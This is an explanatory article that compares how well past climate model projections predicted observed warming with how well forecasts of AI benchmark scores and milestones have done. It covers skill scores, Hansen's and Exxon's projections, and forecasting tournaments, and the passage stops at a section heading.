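# How predictable AI progress is compared with global warming

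## What does each field forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

Climate scientists forecast how far the Earth will warm. A smaller and newer group of researchers forecasts how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become, and how soon. Climate scientists have published model projections of global temperature since 1970, and most of them roughly matched the warming later measured. AI forecasters have a shorter and patchier record, but they can use the fact that a language model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers put more computation into training it. If that curve is as good a basis for forecasting AI as physics is for forecasting warming, AI progress may be about as predictable as the climate.

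Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because "AI forecast" covers several different predictions, some much more like a warming forecast than others.

### What a warming projection contains

Most warming forecasts concern global mean surface temperature, the average temperature near the surface of the whole Earth, given as a difference from a baseline period. Scientists estimate it by interpolating between thermometer and satellite readings that cover the globe unevenly, and they use ice cores and tree rings for earlier times. By these estimates, it has risen almost 1.5°C since the preindustrial era (Michalak and Platt, 2026). *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) judges old models by this measure for practical reasons: it has one of the longest and most accurate observational records of any climate variable, international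 targets refer to it, and it is the output that early models most commonly provide.

Temperature responds to radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by something such as added carbon dioxide, measured in watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues use 3.7 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from such a doubling, once the climate has settled. The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is 3°C, as Somerville (2025) reports in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*. Transient climate response is the warming when carbon dioxide has just doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. It is lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans are still warming at that point. It is also more useful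 for forecasting the next few decades because, as the climate website Skeptical Science notes, a gradual rise is closer to how carbon dioxide has actually increased.

How much coal people will burn depends on technology, population, economic growth and politics, which can't be predicted from physics. Modellers therefore assume a path for the drivers, called a scenario, and calculate the temperature that would follow. The result is called a projection, which is a forecast conditional on the assumed path. In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published projections for three scenarios. Scenario A had emissions that "must eventually be on the high side of reality", Scenario C had drastic cuts, and Scenario B lay between them and was "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Modellers still work this way. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which collects runs of the world's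 climate models in numbered rounds, uses a shared set of scenarios with a deliberately low and a deliberately high extreme.

At most one scenario can come true, and a model with good physics will still get the temperature wrong if people emit more or less than its users assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore judged each old projection twice, once on warming over time and once on warming relative to forcing. The second comparison largely removes the effect of the modellers' wrong guesses about emissions.

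### Why the average can be predictable when the weather is not

Scientists cannot forecast the weather more than a few weeks ahead, but they can project the climate 50 years ahead because they are projecting average conditions, not the weather on particular days. The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007) traces the limit on weather forecasts to a discovery by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in the 1960s. Very small differences in the starting state of the atmosphere grow until they produce very different weather. They can change a storm's path or the day it arrives, but they have little effect on the region's average temperature, which depends on how much energy the Earth absorbs and radiates away. The IPCC compares this to predicting lifespans. Nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but the average for men in industrialised countries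 was known with high confidence to be about 75.

Climate modellers have an easier target than weather forecasters. In an example from the US science agency NOAA's *Why should I trust scientists' climate projections for 50 or 100 years*, modellers try to forecast Chicago's average August high over the 2030s, not the high on August 15, 2035. They call weather forecasting an initial conditions problem because it depends on the starting state, and climate projection a boundary conditions problem because it depends on outside conditions. In *¡AI Caramba!*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2024) lists the main outside conditions: greenhouse gas levels, the sun's output, the Earth's orbit, and emissions of reactive gases and of aerosols, which are fine particles in the air.

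The division between starting state and outside conditions is a little too neat. Global temperature also has internal variability, meaning that it rises and falls without any change in the climate's drivers. A forecast for next year has to account for this, so Hausfather's *Zeke's 2026 and 2027 global temperature forecasts* starts from the previous year's temperature, the latest month's, and the expected state of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) argues that the division also understates the gap between weather and climate, because a climate model must give a physically consistent response to forcing that nobody has yet observed. Schmidt makes a similar point about data. Weather forecasters have 45 years of checked predictions, and tomorrow's weather mostly resembles something in that archive, whereas the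 climate of 2100 lies outside it. AI forecasters face the same problem whenever they predict a system much larger than any yet trained.

### Three things called an AI forecast

AI's closest equivalent to an outside condition is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models drafted most of the review, and four human authors checked it. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, and some forecasters use "effective compute" to mean training compute adjusted for this.

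During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Its average prediction error is called the pretraining loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute. Each doubling of compute cuts the loss by roughly the same fraction, apart from a floor that no amount of training removes. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger model.

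Most people care about downstream capability, meaning what the trained model can do on tasks such as writing software or answering medical questions, rather than the loss itself. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, tests knowledge in 57 subjects. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, against roughly 90% for human experts. Many later models scored in the high 80s, which made them hard to tell apart, and researchers call a benchmark saturated when this happens.

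We can use these terms to distinguish the kinds of prediction called "AI forecasts". The narrowest kind is a prediction of the loss of a planned training run. The target is exact, the developer controls the main driver, and the result is known when the run ends.

A second kind of forecast predicts a benchmark score by a date. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt, whose *Forecasting AI Overview* collects several such exercises, predicted the best scores that any model would reach by June 2023 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The target is still exact, but the forecaster has to guess how much compute companies will buy, how far algorithms will improve and which problems developers will work on. A climate modeller would treat most of these as assumptions of the scenario, but here they are part of the prediction, so errors in them count against the forecaster.

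The third kind predicts when some broad milestone will arrive, such as AI that equals people at most work. The predicted date depends heavily on how the target is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may be the time employers would take to adopt the machines, but the review also attributes large differences to the framing of the question. Such forecasts can also change by years without much new evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports a shift of roughly three to five years in its median date for fully automated coding within eight months, and attributes more of it to improvements in the forecasting model than to new evidence.

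*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most early AI forecasts may have done badly because their target was vague. It gives chess as a counterexample. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Forecasters can't do the same for "machine intelligence" in general because it has no comparable rating.

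### Error, skill and calibration

The simplest way to judge a forecast is by its error, the gap between the forecast and the outcome. An error is hard to interpret alone, so forecasters often convert it to a skill score, which compares it with the error of some simple rule. Hausfather and colleagues use the rule "no change". In its usual form the score is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the simple rule).

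A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the rule scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A skill score means little unless the reader knows which rule the forecast was compared with. Suppose the best AI system scores 40% on a benchmark today, a forecaster predicts 55% in a year, and the outcome is 70%. The forecaster missed by 15 points and "no change" would have missed by 30, so the forecaster's skill relative to "no change" is 1 − 15/30 = 0.5. But "no change" is an easy rule to beat when a quantity has a strong trend, as both global temperature and benchmark scores do. If the score had risen by 25 points in the previous year, someone who expected the same rise again would have predicted 65% and missed by 5. Against that rule, the forecaster's skill is 1 − 15/5 = −2.

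Forecasts in the form of probabilities need a different test, called calibration. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, about 10 should happen. If 25 happen, the probabilities were too low. No single event can show this, because things with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. Calibration also doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

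Calibration is a reasonable test for forecasters who answer many short questions. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasting platform Metaculus has a good record on its resolved questions. Superforecasters were selected for their high accuracy on such questions in earlier forecasting tournaments. Neither record necessarily means that they can accurately forecast the arrival of human-level AI, which would happen once and has no resolved cases.

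Long-run warming shares this weakness to some extent. There is only one temperature record, so a dozen old projections of the same warming are not a dozen independent trials. Hausfather and colleagues instead use skill scores and a consistency test. A projection passes the test if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming includes zero. Larger uncertainty makes the test easier to pass, so the result is best read together with the size of the error.

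### The disagreement, and the comparison with older fields

People who think AI progress is predictable point to scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it. These laws have held over increases in compute of several orders of magnitude, and compute has grown at a fairly steady rate. They argue that a forecaster who knows how much developers will spend can predict a good deal about the resulting models.

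Other sources focus on surprises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that AI capabilities have repeatedly surprised experts for more than a decade. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) looks back at a table of AI's important abilities that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, so extending its trends would have missed most of what mattered nine years later. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) returns to forecasts for 2026 that its author, who works at the evaluation group METR, made on January 14. By the following month, those for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". METR's own measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

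These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is based mainly on loss and the second on downstream capability. It is unclear how well forecasts of one predict the other, especially if there are emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones without a visible gradual improvement. Sarma and colleagues grade the evidence in a similar order. They rate compute trends as a highly robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one, and specific dates for human-level AI as a low one. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate its predictions will prove.

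The same review compares AI forecasting with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, which have competing research groups, national agencies and decades of refinement. Forecasting human-level AI from compute has few independent models and few modellers, and the reviewers judge that it "more closely resembles early-stage climate projection or pandemic preparedness modeling". The data are also immature. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones but became an audit after its author found that capability records were seldom linked to resource records and that new benchmark versions did not always keep the old scale.

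Still, the likeness to early climate projection is less discouraging than the reviewers seem to intend, because a small, young field can forecast well. The first warming projections, in the early 1970s, came from a few people using very simple models, and several proved roughly right. But the early climate modellers had a physical account of how carbon dioxide warms the surface, and the blogger Dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, sees that kind of understanding as the difference between the two fields. Dynomight recommends a mechanistic model for global temperature, one that calculates the outcome from the parts of a system and their interactions, because "we basically understand how all of it works". Nobody has a comparable understanding of the parts of AI progress, and Dynomight asks what similar mathematics adds to the forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which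 AI soon automates AI research.

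## How well did the climate models of 1970 to 2007 predict later warming?

Most of the models predicted later warming well. Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections with the warming that followed and found that 10 were statistically consistent with it. The number rose to 14 when they allowed for wrong assumptions about greenhouse gases and other drivers of warming. Some of the early successes came partly from errors that cancelled each other out, and critics dispute the allowance for wrong assumptions. But a separate set of projections from scientists at the oil company Exxon did about as well, and warming has continued since the comparison ended in 2017.

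### How the comparison worked

Modellers often check a climate model with a hindcast, in which they run it over past decades and compare the output with measurements. This is a weak test of how well the model predicts, because they knew those measurements when they built it and may have adjusted its uncertain parts to fit. Hausfather and colleagues instead compared each projection only with measurements from the years after its publication.

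"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" assessed 17 projections. Fourteen came from the 11 papers it found from before the early 1990s that gave future temperatures together with future forcing, or at least future carbon dioxide concentrations. The other three were the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, added because most modelling from the mid-1990s onward fed into the IPCC's assessments. The paper also scored the models behind the 2007 report but left them out of the 17 because ten years of data were too few to show much.

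The early projections came from energy balance models, which calculate temperature from the energy the Earth absorbs and gives off. Some of these models have only a few equations. In the late 1980s, researchers began using general circulation models for such projections. These simulate the movement of the atmosphere and, in later versions, the oceans.

The simpler of the two comparisons was of warming over time. The researchers compared the projected trend from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner, with five records of observed temperature. This comparison was slightly unfavourable to the models because their output was air temperature everywhere, whereas the observed records use water temperature over the oceans, which rises more slowly. Using water temperature over the oceans for the models too would have lowered their trends by about 7%.

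The other comparison was of warming per unit of forcing, which the researchers express as an implied transient climate response:

implied transient response = F₂ₓ × (ΔT ÷ ΔF)

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing over the same period, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. The ratio ΔT ÷ ΔF is the slope of a line fitted to temperature plotted against forcing. If a model warms by 0.5°C while its forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, its implied response is 3.7 × 0.5, or 1.85°C. If the modeller had assumed twice as much forcing and the model had warmed twice as much, the implied response would be the same. It therefore measures how strongly the model's climate responds to forcing, and a wrong guess about emissions has little effect on it.

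The same calculation for the real world requires the actual forcing, which nobody knows exactly, so the researchers used 1,000 estimates of it. They left out volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun because the formula treats warming as proportional to forcing. That is a fair approximation when forcing grows steadily, but temperature doesn't respond immediately and proportionally to a sudden change.

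### The results

Seven of the 17 projections failed on warming over time, four because they showed too much warming and three because they showed too little. On warming per unit of forcing, five of those seven passed and one of the other ten failed, which left three failures.

The average skill score was 0.69 on both comparisons, so the typical error was a little under a third of the error from assuming no change. Beating that assumption was more impressive in the early 1970s than after about 1988, when extending the previous decade's trend would also have predicted warming. In the early 1970s, global temperature had been roughly flat since 1945, and many scientists thought the world had been cooling. Extending the recent record would have given a forecast of little or no warming, and the modellers who forecast a clear rise did much better.

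One of the scenarios that Hansen and colleagues published in 1981 had the highest score on warming over time, 0.93. J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection scored 0.83 on both comparisons. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, calls it the most accurate early model but adds that its accuracy was "somewhat fortuitous".

A 1971 projection by the NASA scientists Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider had the worst score, 0.19. Their model had a climate sensitivity of 0.8°C, while most others of the decade had 2°C or more. Schmidt attributes the low figure mainly to two omissions: the model did not let the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, adjust its temperature to the added carbon dioxide, and it left out the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider acknowledged the problem in 1975 and redid the calculation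 with Starley Thompson in 1981, producing a projection that scored 0.76. He could find the mistake by rechecking the physics, when the temperature record showed no clear warming to compare the projection with.

The scores below cover these projections and several that come up later. Each score is the median of a range, and some ranges are wide.

| Projection | Period | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
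|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
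| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

### Hansen's three scenarios

Hansen's 1988 projections are the most disputed of the set, partly because he presented them in testimony to the US Congress that year. Scenario B, which Hansen and colleagues thought the most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than occurred by 2017.

Much of the excess warming in Scenario B came from its forcing, which grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. The carbon dioxide was close to right, but the scenario had too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases that includes the refrigerants later restricted to protect the ozone layer.

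Errors in the drivers explain only part of the excess warming. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so by this rough estimate the model still warmed about a fifth too much per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues count the model as consistent with observations because the gap is within the combined uncertainty about the temperature trend and the real forcing. This shows that the data can't distinguish the model's response from the Earth's, which is weaker than showing that the two were equal.

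Scenario C failed both comparisons. In that scenario, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, but temperature keeps rising for a while because the oceans are still warming in response to earlier forcing. The ratio of warming to forcing therefore comes out too high. The paper treats this failure as a limit of its method, which is reasonable, since the same model passed with steadily growing forcing.

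More recent data have brought Scenario B closer to the observations. In RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, the observed trend since 1984 is 0.23°C per decade, compared with 0.35°C, 0.29°C and 0.15°C for Scenarios A, B and C. Scenario B now overestimates the trend by about a quarter. Part of the change comes from the earlier starting year and part from rapid warming in the past decade, so it is not evidence that Hansen's model was better than it looked in 2017.

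In a comment under Schmidt's article, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. wrote that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He also repeated a complaint from 2008 that the forecasts of 1988, 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 could not all be right because they differed. The comparison of warming over time supports the first point for Scenarios A and B. The second is a fair warning about counting how many forecasts passed, since several different forecasts can each be consistent with the same observations.

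### Errors that cancelled

Some 1970s projections of warming were about right because two errors offset each other. Syukuro Manabe, J. Murray Mitchell and George Benson, all in 1970, and Wallace Broecker in 1975 assumed that the atmosphere reaches its new temperature as soon as forcing rises. Because the oceans take up heat and delay the warming, these models warmed too much for a given forcing. But the modellers also counted only carbon dioxide, and leaving out methane and the other greenhouse gases made their forcing too low.

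Mitchell's projection shows the clearest difference between the two measures. It scored 0.91 on warming over time, among the best in the study, but 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing, among the worst. It is also the only projection that passed on the first measure and failed on the second.

The climate researcher Nic Lewis takes the argument further in a note attached to a critique by the economist Ross McKitrick (2020). Total forcing has grown more than 50% faster since 1970 than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. Lewis reasons that if an early model had the right warming and the right carbon dioxide, its response to forcing must have been more than 50% too strong. The arithmetic is sound, but among the 1970s projections the premise fits only Mitchell's. Hausfather and colleagues found that it alone had carbon dioxide growing at about the observed rate. Most of the others had it growing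 too fast, which made up for some of the forcing from the gases they left out, so their responses need not have been that much too strong.

Broecker's 1975 paper, which helped to popularise the phrase "global warming", predicted that a pronounced warming was about to start, and one did start in 1976–1977. In *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (2017), Broecker calls this success "dumb luck".

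Broecker's prediction was lucky in its timing. He had to explain why the world was not yet warming although carbon dioxide was rising, so he turned to an ice core from Camp Century in northern Greenland. The oxygen in its layers seemed to record past temperatures and showed cycles of about 80 and 180 years. Broecker extended these cycles forward and concluded that a natural cooling had been hiding the effect of carbon dioxide and would soon give way to a natural warming that would add to it. Later ice cores from southern and central Greenland did not show the cycles. The Camp Century record turned out to resemble an index of North Atlantic weather patterns, and Broecker eventually concluded that it could not stand in for global temperature.

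The missing warming had a simpler explanation. Between 1959 and 1975, carbon dioxide rose from 315 to about 330 parts per million, enough to warm the Earth by roughly 0.1°C. Temperature can change by up to 0.3°C from one year to the next, so a rise of 0.1°C would have been very hard to see. The physics of carbon dioxide was sound enough for a forecast several decades ahead, but it gave Broecker no good way to predict which year the warming would become visible.

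McKitrick suspects another coincidence in the match between models and observations. The 1970s were unusually cold, and there is evidence that internal variability added to the warming from the late 1970s until about 2008. A model that attributed all of this warming to carbon dioxide would need too strong a response to match it. This is a reasonable worry about projections that end in 2000, as most of the earliest ones do, but it is less convincing for the whole record. If internal variability had caused much of the warming, we would expect warming to slow once that contribution ended, but the trend from 1984 to now is higher than the trend from 1984 to 2017.

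The later successes do not depend on the same pair of errors. Schneider and Thompson's 1981 paper was about the delay in the climate's response, and in 1993 Manabe and Ronald Stouffer used a model that joined the atmosphere to an ocean. Both projections passed the test of warming per unit of forcing, with scores of 0.82 and 0.87.

### Does correcting for forcing flatter the models?

A planner who relied on Scenario B in 1988 would have prepared for far too much warming. Learning 30 years later that the physics was sound and only the methane assumptions were wrong would not have helped. Anyone who uses a projection also relies on its scenario, so the relevant test for planning is whether the projection matched warming over time, which 10 of the 17 projections did.

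Hausfather and colleagues reply that modellers cannot be expected to forecast emissions, which is why they publish several scenarios. To decide whether to trust a model's result for a new scenario, we need to know how well it turned forcing into warming. A comparison that also includes the modeller's guesses about industry will make some models look worse than they are and others better. Scenario B would look worse because of its methane assumptions, and Mitchell's prediction would look better because two errors cancelled.

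The correction turned Mitchell's pass into a failure and lowered the scores of several other 1970s projections, and the average skill score stayed at 0.69. The number of passes rose partly because uncertainty about the real forcing widens the margin for error, but all five projections that moved from failure to pass also had higher skill scores after the correction.

Schmidt names two weak points in the correction. A watt per square metre of forcing from one cause may not warm the surface exactly as much as the same forcing from another. The real forcing also remains uncertain, mainly because nobody knows precisely how much aerosols have cooled the Earth. Schmidt says that neither matters much when forcing grows almost linearly.

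McKitrick raises a statistical objection. According to his tests, temperature fluctuates around a steady trend, while forcing drifts upwards without returning to one. Fitting a line between two such different series can make an estimate look far more precise than it is, so McKitrick instead compared the year-to-year changes in temperature with those in forcing. The resulting ranges for the Earth's response were wide enough to include zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concludes that the records are too short to test the models in this way.

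McKitrick acknowledges that his method "wipes out a lot of information in the data", including any effect that takes years to appear. The oceans delay much of the warming, so a method that looks at changes within single years will miss most of the effect it is meant to measure. The ranges are therefore wide mainly because of the method. He may still be right that the original error bars are too narrow.

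McKitrick also reran the comparison of warming over time after removing the effects of El Niño and of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the Earth early in the period. This lowered the observed trend for 1988 to 2017 from 0.20°C to 0.15°C per decade. Scenario B and the IPCC's 1990 projection then showed significantly too much warming, and the IPCC's 1995 projection showed significantly too little. The adjustment matters for projections that begin just before the eruption, but he found that it makes little difference for periods that start after 1995.

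The same dispute could arise over AI forecasts. A forecaster who expected companies to buy more computing power than they did might ask for the same allowance that Hansen received. Granting it would be fair only if the forecaster had stated in advance both the computing power they assumed and how capability would depend on it. The climate papers could be corrected because the modelers had written down how much carbon dioxide they assumed.

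### Exxon's internal projections

A second set of old projections comes from Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. They found 16 usable projections in 12 documents dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside work.

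Supran and colleagues applied the two comparisons that Hausfather and colleagues had used, with data up to 2019. Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, and 12 were consistent with observed warming per unit of forcing. Their headline result is that 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent, depending on the comparison and on whether several scenarios in one graph count separately. The projections had an average skill score of 67% on both comparisons and average warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 69% and 0.19°C for the academic and government models.

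The best projection, from a 1985 paper, scored 99% on warming over time. The worst, which an Exxon scientist took from outside work and showed to management in 1977, scored 22% on warming over time and −49% on warming per unit of forcing, where it did worse than a forecast of no change. One projection from 1982 scored 82% but narrowly failed the consistency test, which was harder to pass because the projection had no error bars.

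Exxon's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural ups and downs. Their median estimate, from 11 documents written between 1979 and 1985, was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on global temperature. Broecker also forecast timing correctly, but by luck. Exxon's scientists were estimating when a slowly growing signal would exceed the usual noise, which can be calculated using physics and statistics.

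The Exxon study is only partly independent of the earlier one, because both compare projections with the same observed warming, the models share much of their physics, and two of the projections appear in both collections. It does make it less plausible that the academic projections came out right because researchers favoured high figures. Exxon had no commercial reason to overstate the effect of its products, and its scientists projected nearly the same rate of warming.

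### Newer models and the record to 2025

The models behind the IPCC's 2007 report were too recent to include in the main count of 17, but they can now be tested against nearly two decades of later measurements. In *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025), on Skeptical Science, Hausfather compares them and the models from the two later CMIP rounds with temperatures up to 2025. The figures below are averages for each group of models under a mid-range scenario.

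| Group of models | Modellers ran them in about | Warming since 1970 compared with observations | Average passes 1.5°C in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | about the same | 2030 |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | about 10% faster | 2030 |
| CMIP6, all models | 2020 | about 25% faster | 2025 |
| CMIP6, screened | 2020 | about the same | 2030 |

Most of each comparison is a hindcast, because the CMIP3 modellers used measured greenhouse gases and other drivers up to 2000, the CMIP5 modellers up to 2005 and the CMIP6 modellers up to about 2014. But over periods that begin after 2000, the world has warmed faster than nearly all the CMIP3 models projected, and its warming is at or above the high end of the CMIP5 projections. It is unclear how much of this acceleration will last.

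The CMIP6 models are the newest and most detailed, yet as a group they fit the period since 1970 worst, so adding detail to a model can evidently make its global average less accurate. The poor fit comes from a subset known as "hot models". According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of the CMIP6 models have a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% are more sensitive than any model in CMIP5. The IPCC's likely range is 2.5°C to 4°C. The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble with that too.

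Earlier IPCC reports mostly gave every model equal weight. For its 2021 report, the IPCC instead combined the models with observed temperatures and other evidence about climate sensitivity. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the simple average of the CMIP6 models, depending on the scenario. An analysis in Carbon Brief showed that researchers can get nearly the same result by dropping every model with a transient climate response outside 1.4°C to 2.2°C, which removes about 40% of the models.

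The screened models fit the warming since 1970 well, but this is weak evidence of skill because the range used to screen them is partly based on the same temperature record. Their projections still have to be tested against future years. The hot models could still be right. Carbon Brief puts the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%, and Hausfather thinks it is too early to say whether the rapid warming of the past 15 years is evidence for these models.

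*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update that follows the IPCC's methods, gives the latest measurements. In 2025 the Earth was 1.39°C warmer than in 1850–1900, with an uncertainty of 0.13°C either way. The best estimate of the human contribution is 1.37°C, with a likely range of 1.1°C to 1.7°C. A single year can differ from the underlying level. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing on the same results, gives 1.52°C for 2024, when a strong El Niño raised temperatures. Warming averaged 1.26°C over 2016–2025, of which 1.24°C was human-caused.

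The human contribution to warming is estimated rather than measured directly. Forster and colleagues combine three methods of separating it from natural changes. Two of these use climate model simulations, so observed warming is a more independent check on the models. They estimate that human-caused warming is currently increasing by 0.27°C per decade, with a likely range of 0.2°C to 0.4°C, and expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C in about 2030. The average of the CMIP3 models, run in about 2004, passes 1.5°C at about the same time.

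## How well have forecasts of AI capability done?

AI forecasters have been less accurate than climate modellers, though their accuracy varies a lot with the question. Several groups came close when they predicted a benchmark score about a year ahead. Most groups that forecast further ahead underestimated progress, and AI researchers' forecasts about unsolved problems in mathematics were wrong by decades. The record is also short, since most formal forecasts about language models date from 2021 or later, so the known results all come from the same few years of rapid progress.

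### An early contest and a sudden jump

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best scores any AI system would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The other two tested whether a system could recognise actions in videos and whether it could recognise images altered to mislead it.

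Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results, which came in June 2022. When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 68%. They had given scores this high almost no probability. Progress was somewhat faster than they predicted on videos and somewhat slower on altered images.

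The MATH result came from a single model, Minerva, whose developers published it on the day the question closed. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. The size of the error therefore depended heavily on the closing date, but the forecasters were still wrong to treat such a jump as nearly impossible.

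Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range the forecasters could give. Steinhardt doubts that this explains much. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

Forecasts for the second year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023, and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, a little below the middle of his range, and the best MMLU score was a little above the middle. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that a developer could have reached 74.2% just by combining two methods that were already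 public.

Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the improvement to come from, so he could check whether he was right for the right reasons. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models. On MATH, he named most of the sources but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. This resembles the climate researchers' check of warming against forcing, but it is much looser, because he had to guess afterwards how much each source had contributed.

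### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute recruited both superforecasters and experts in each subject. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions.

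The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

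| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did clearly better on AI, but even they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. All four results followed from the same improvement in language models, so someone who underestimated it would have been wrong on every question.

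Some of the superforecasters also seem to have missed recent news. In the first round, they gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt notes that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva's result.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many of the questions it chose concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

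The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

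### One year ahead: forecasts for 2025

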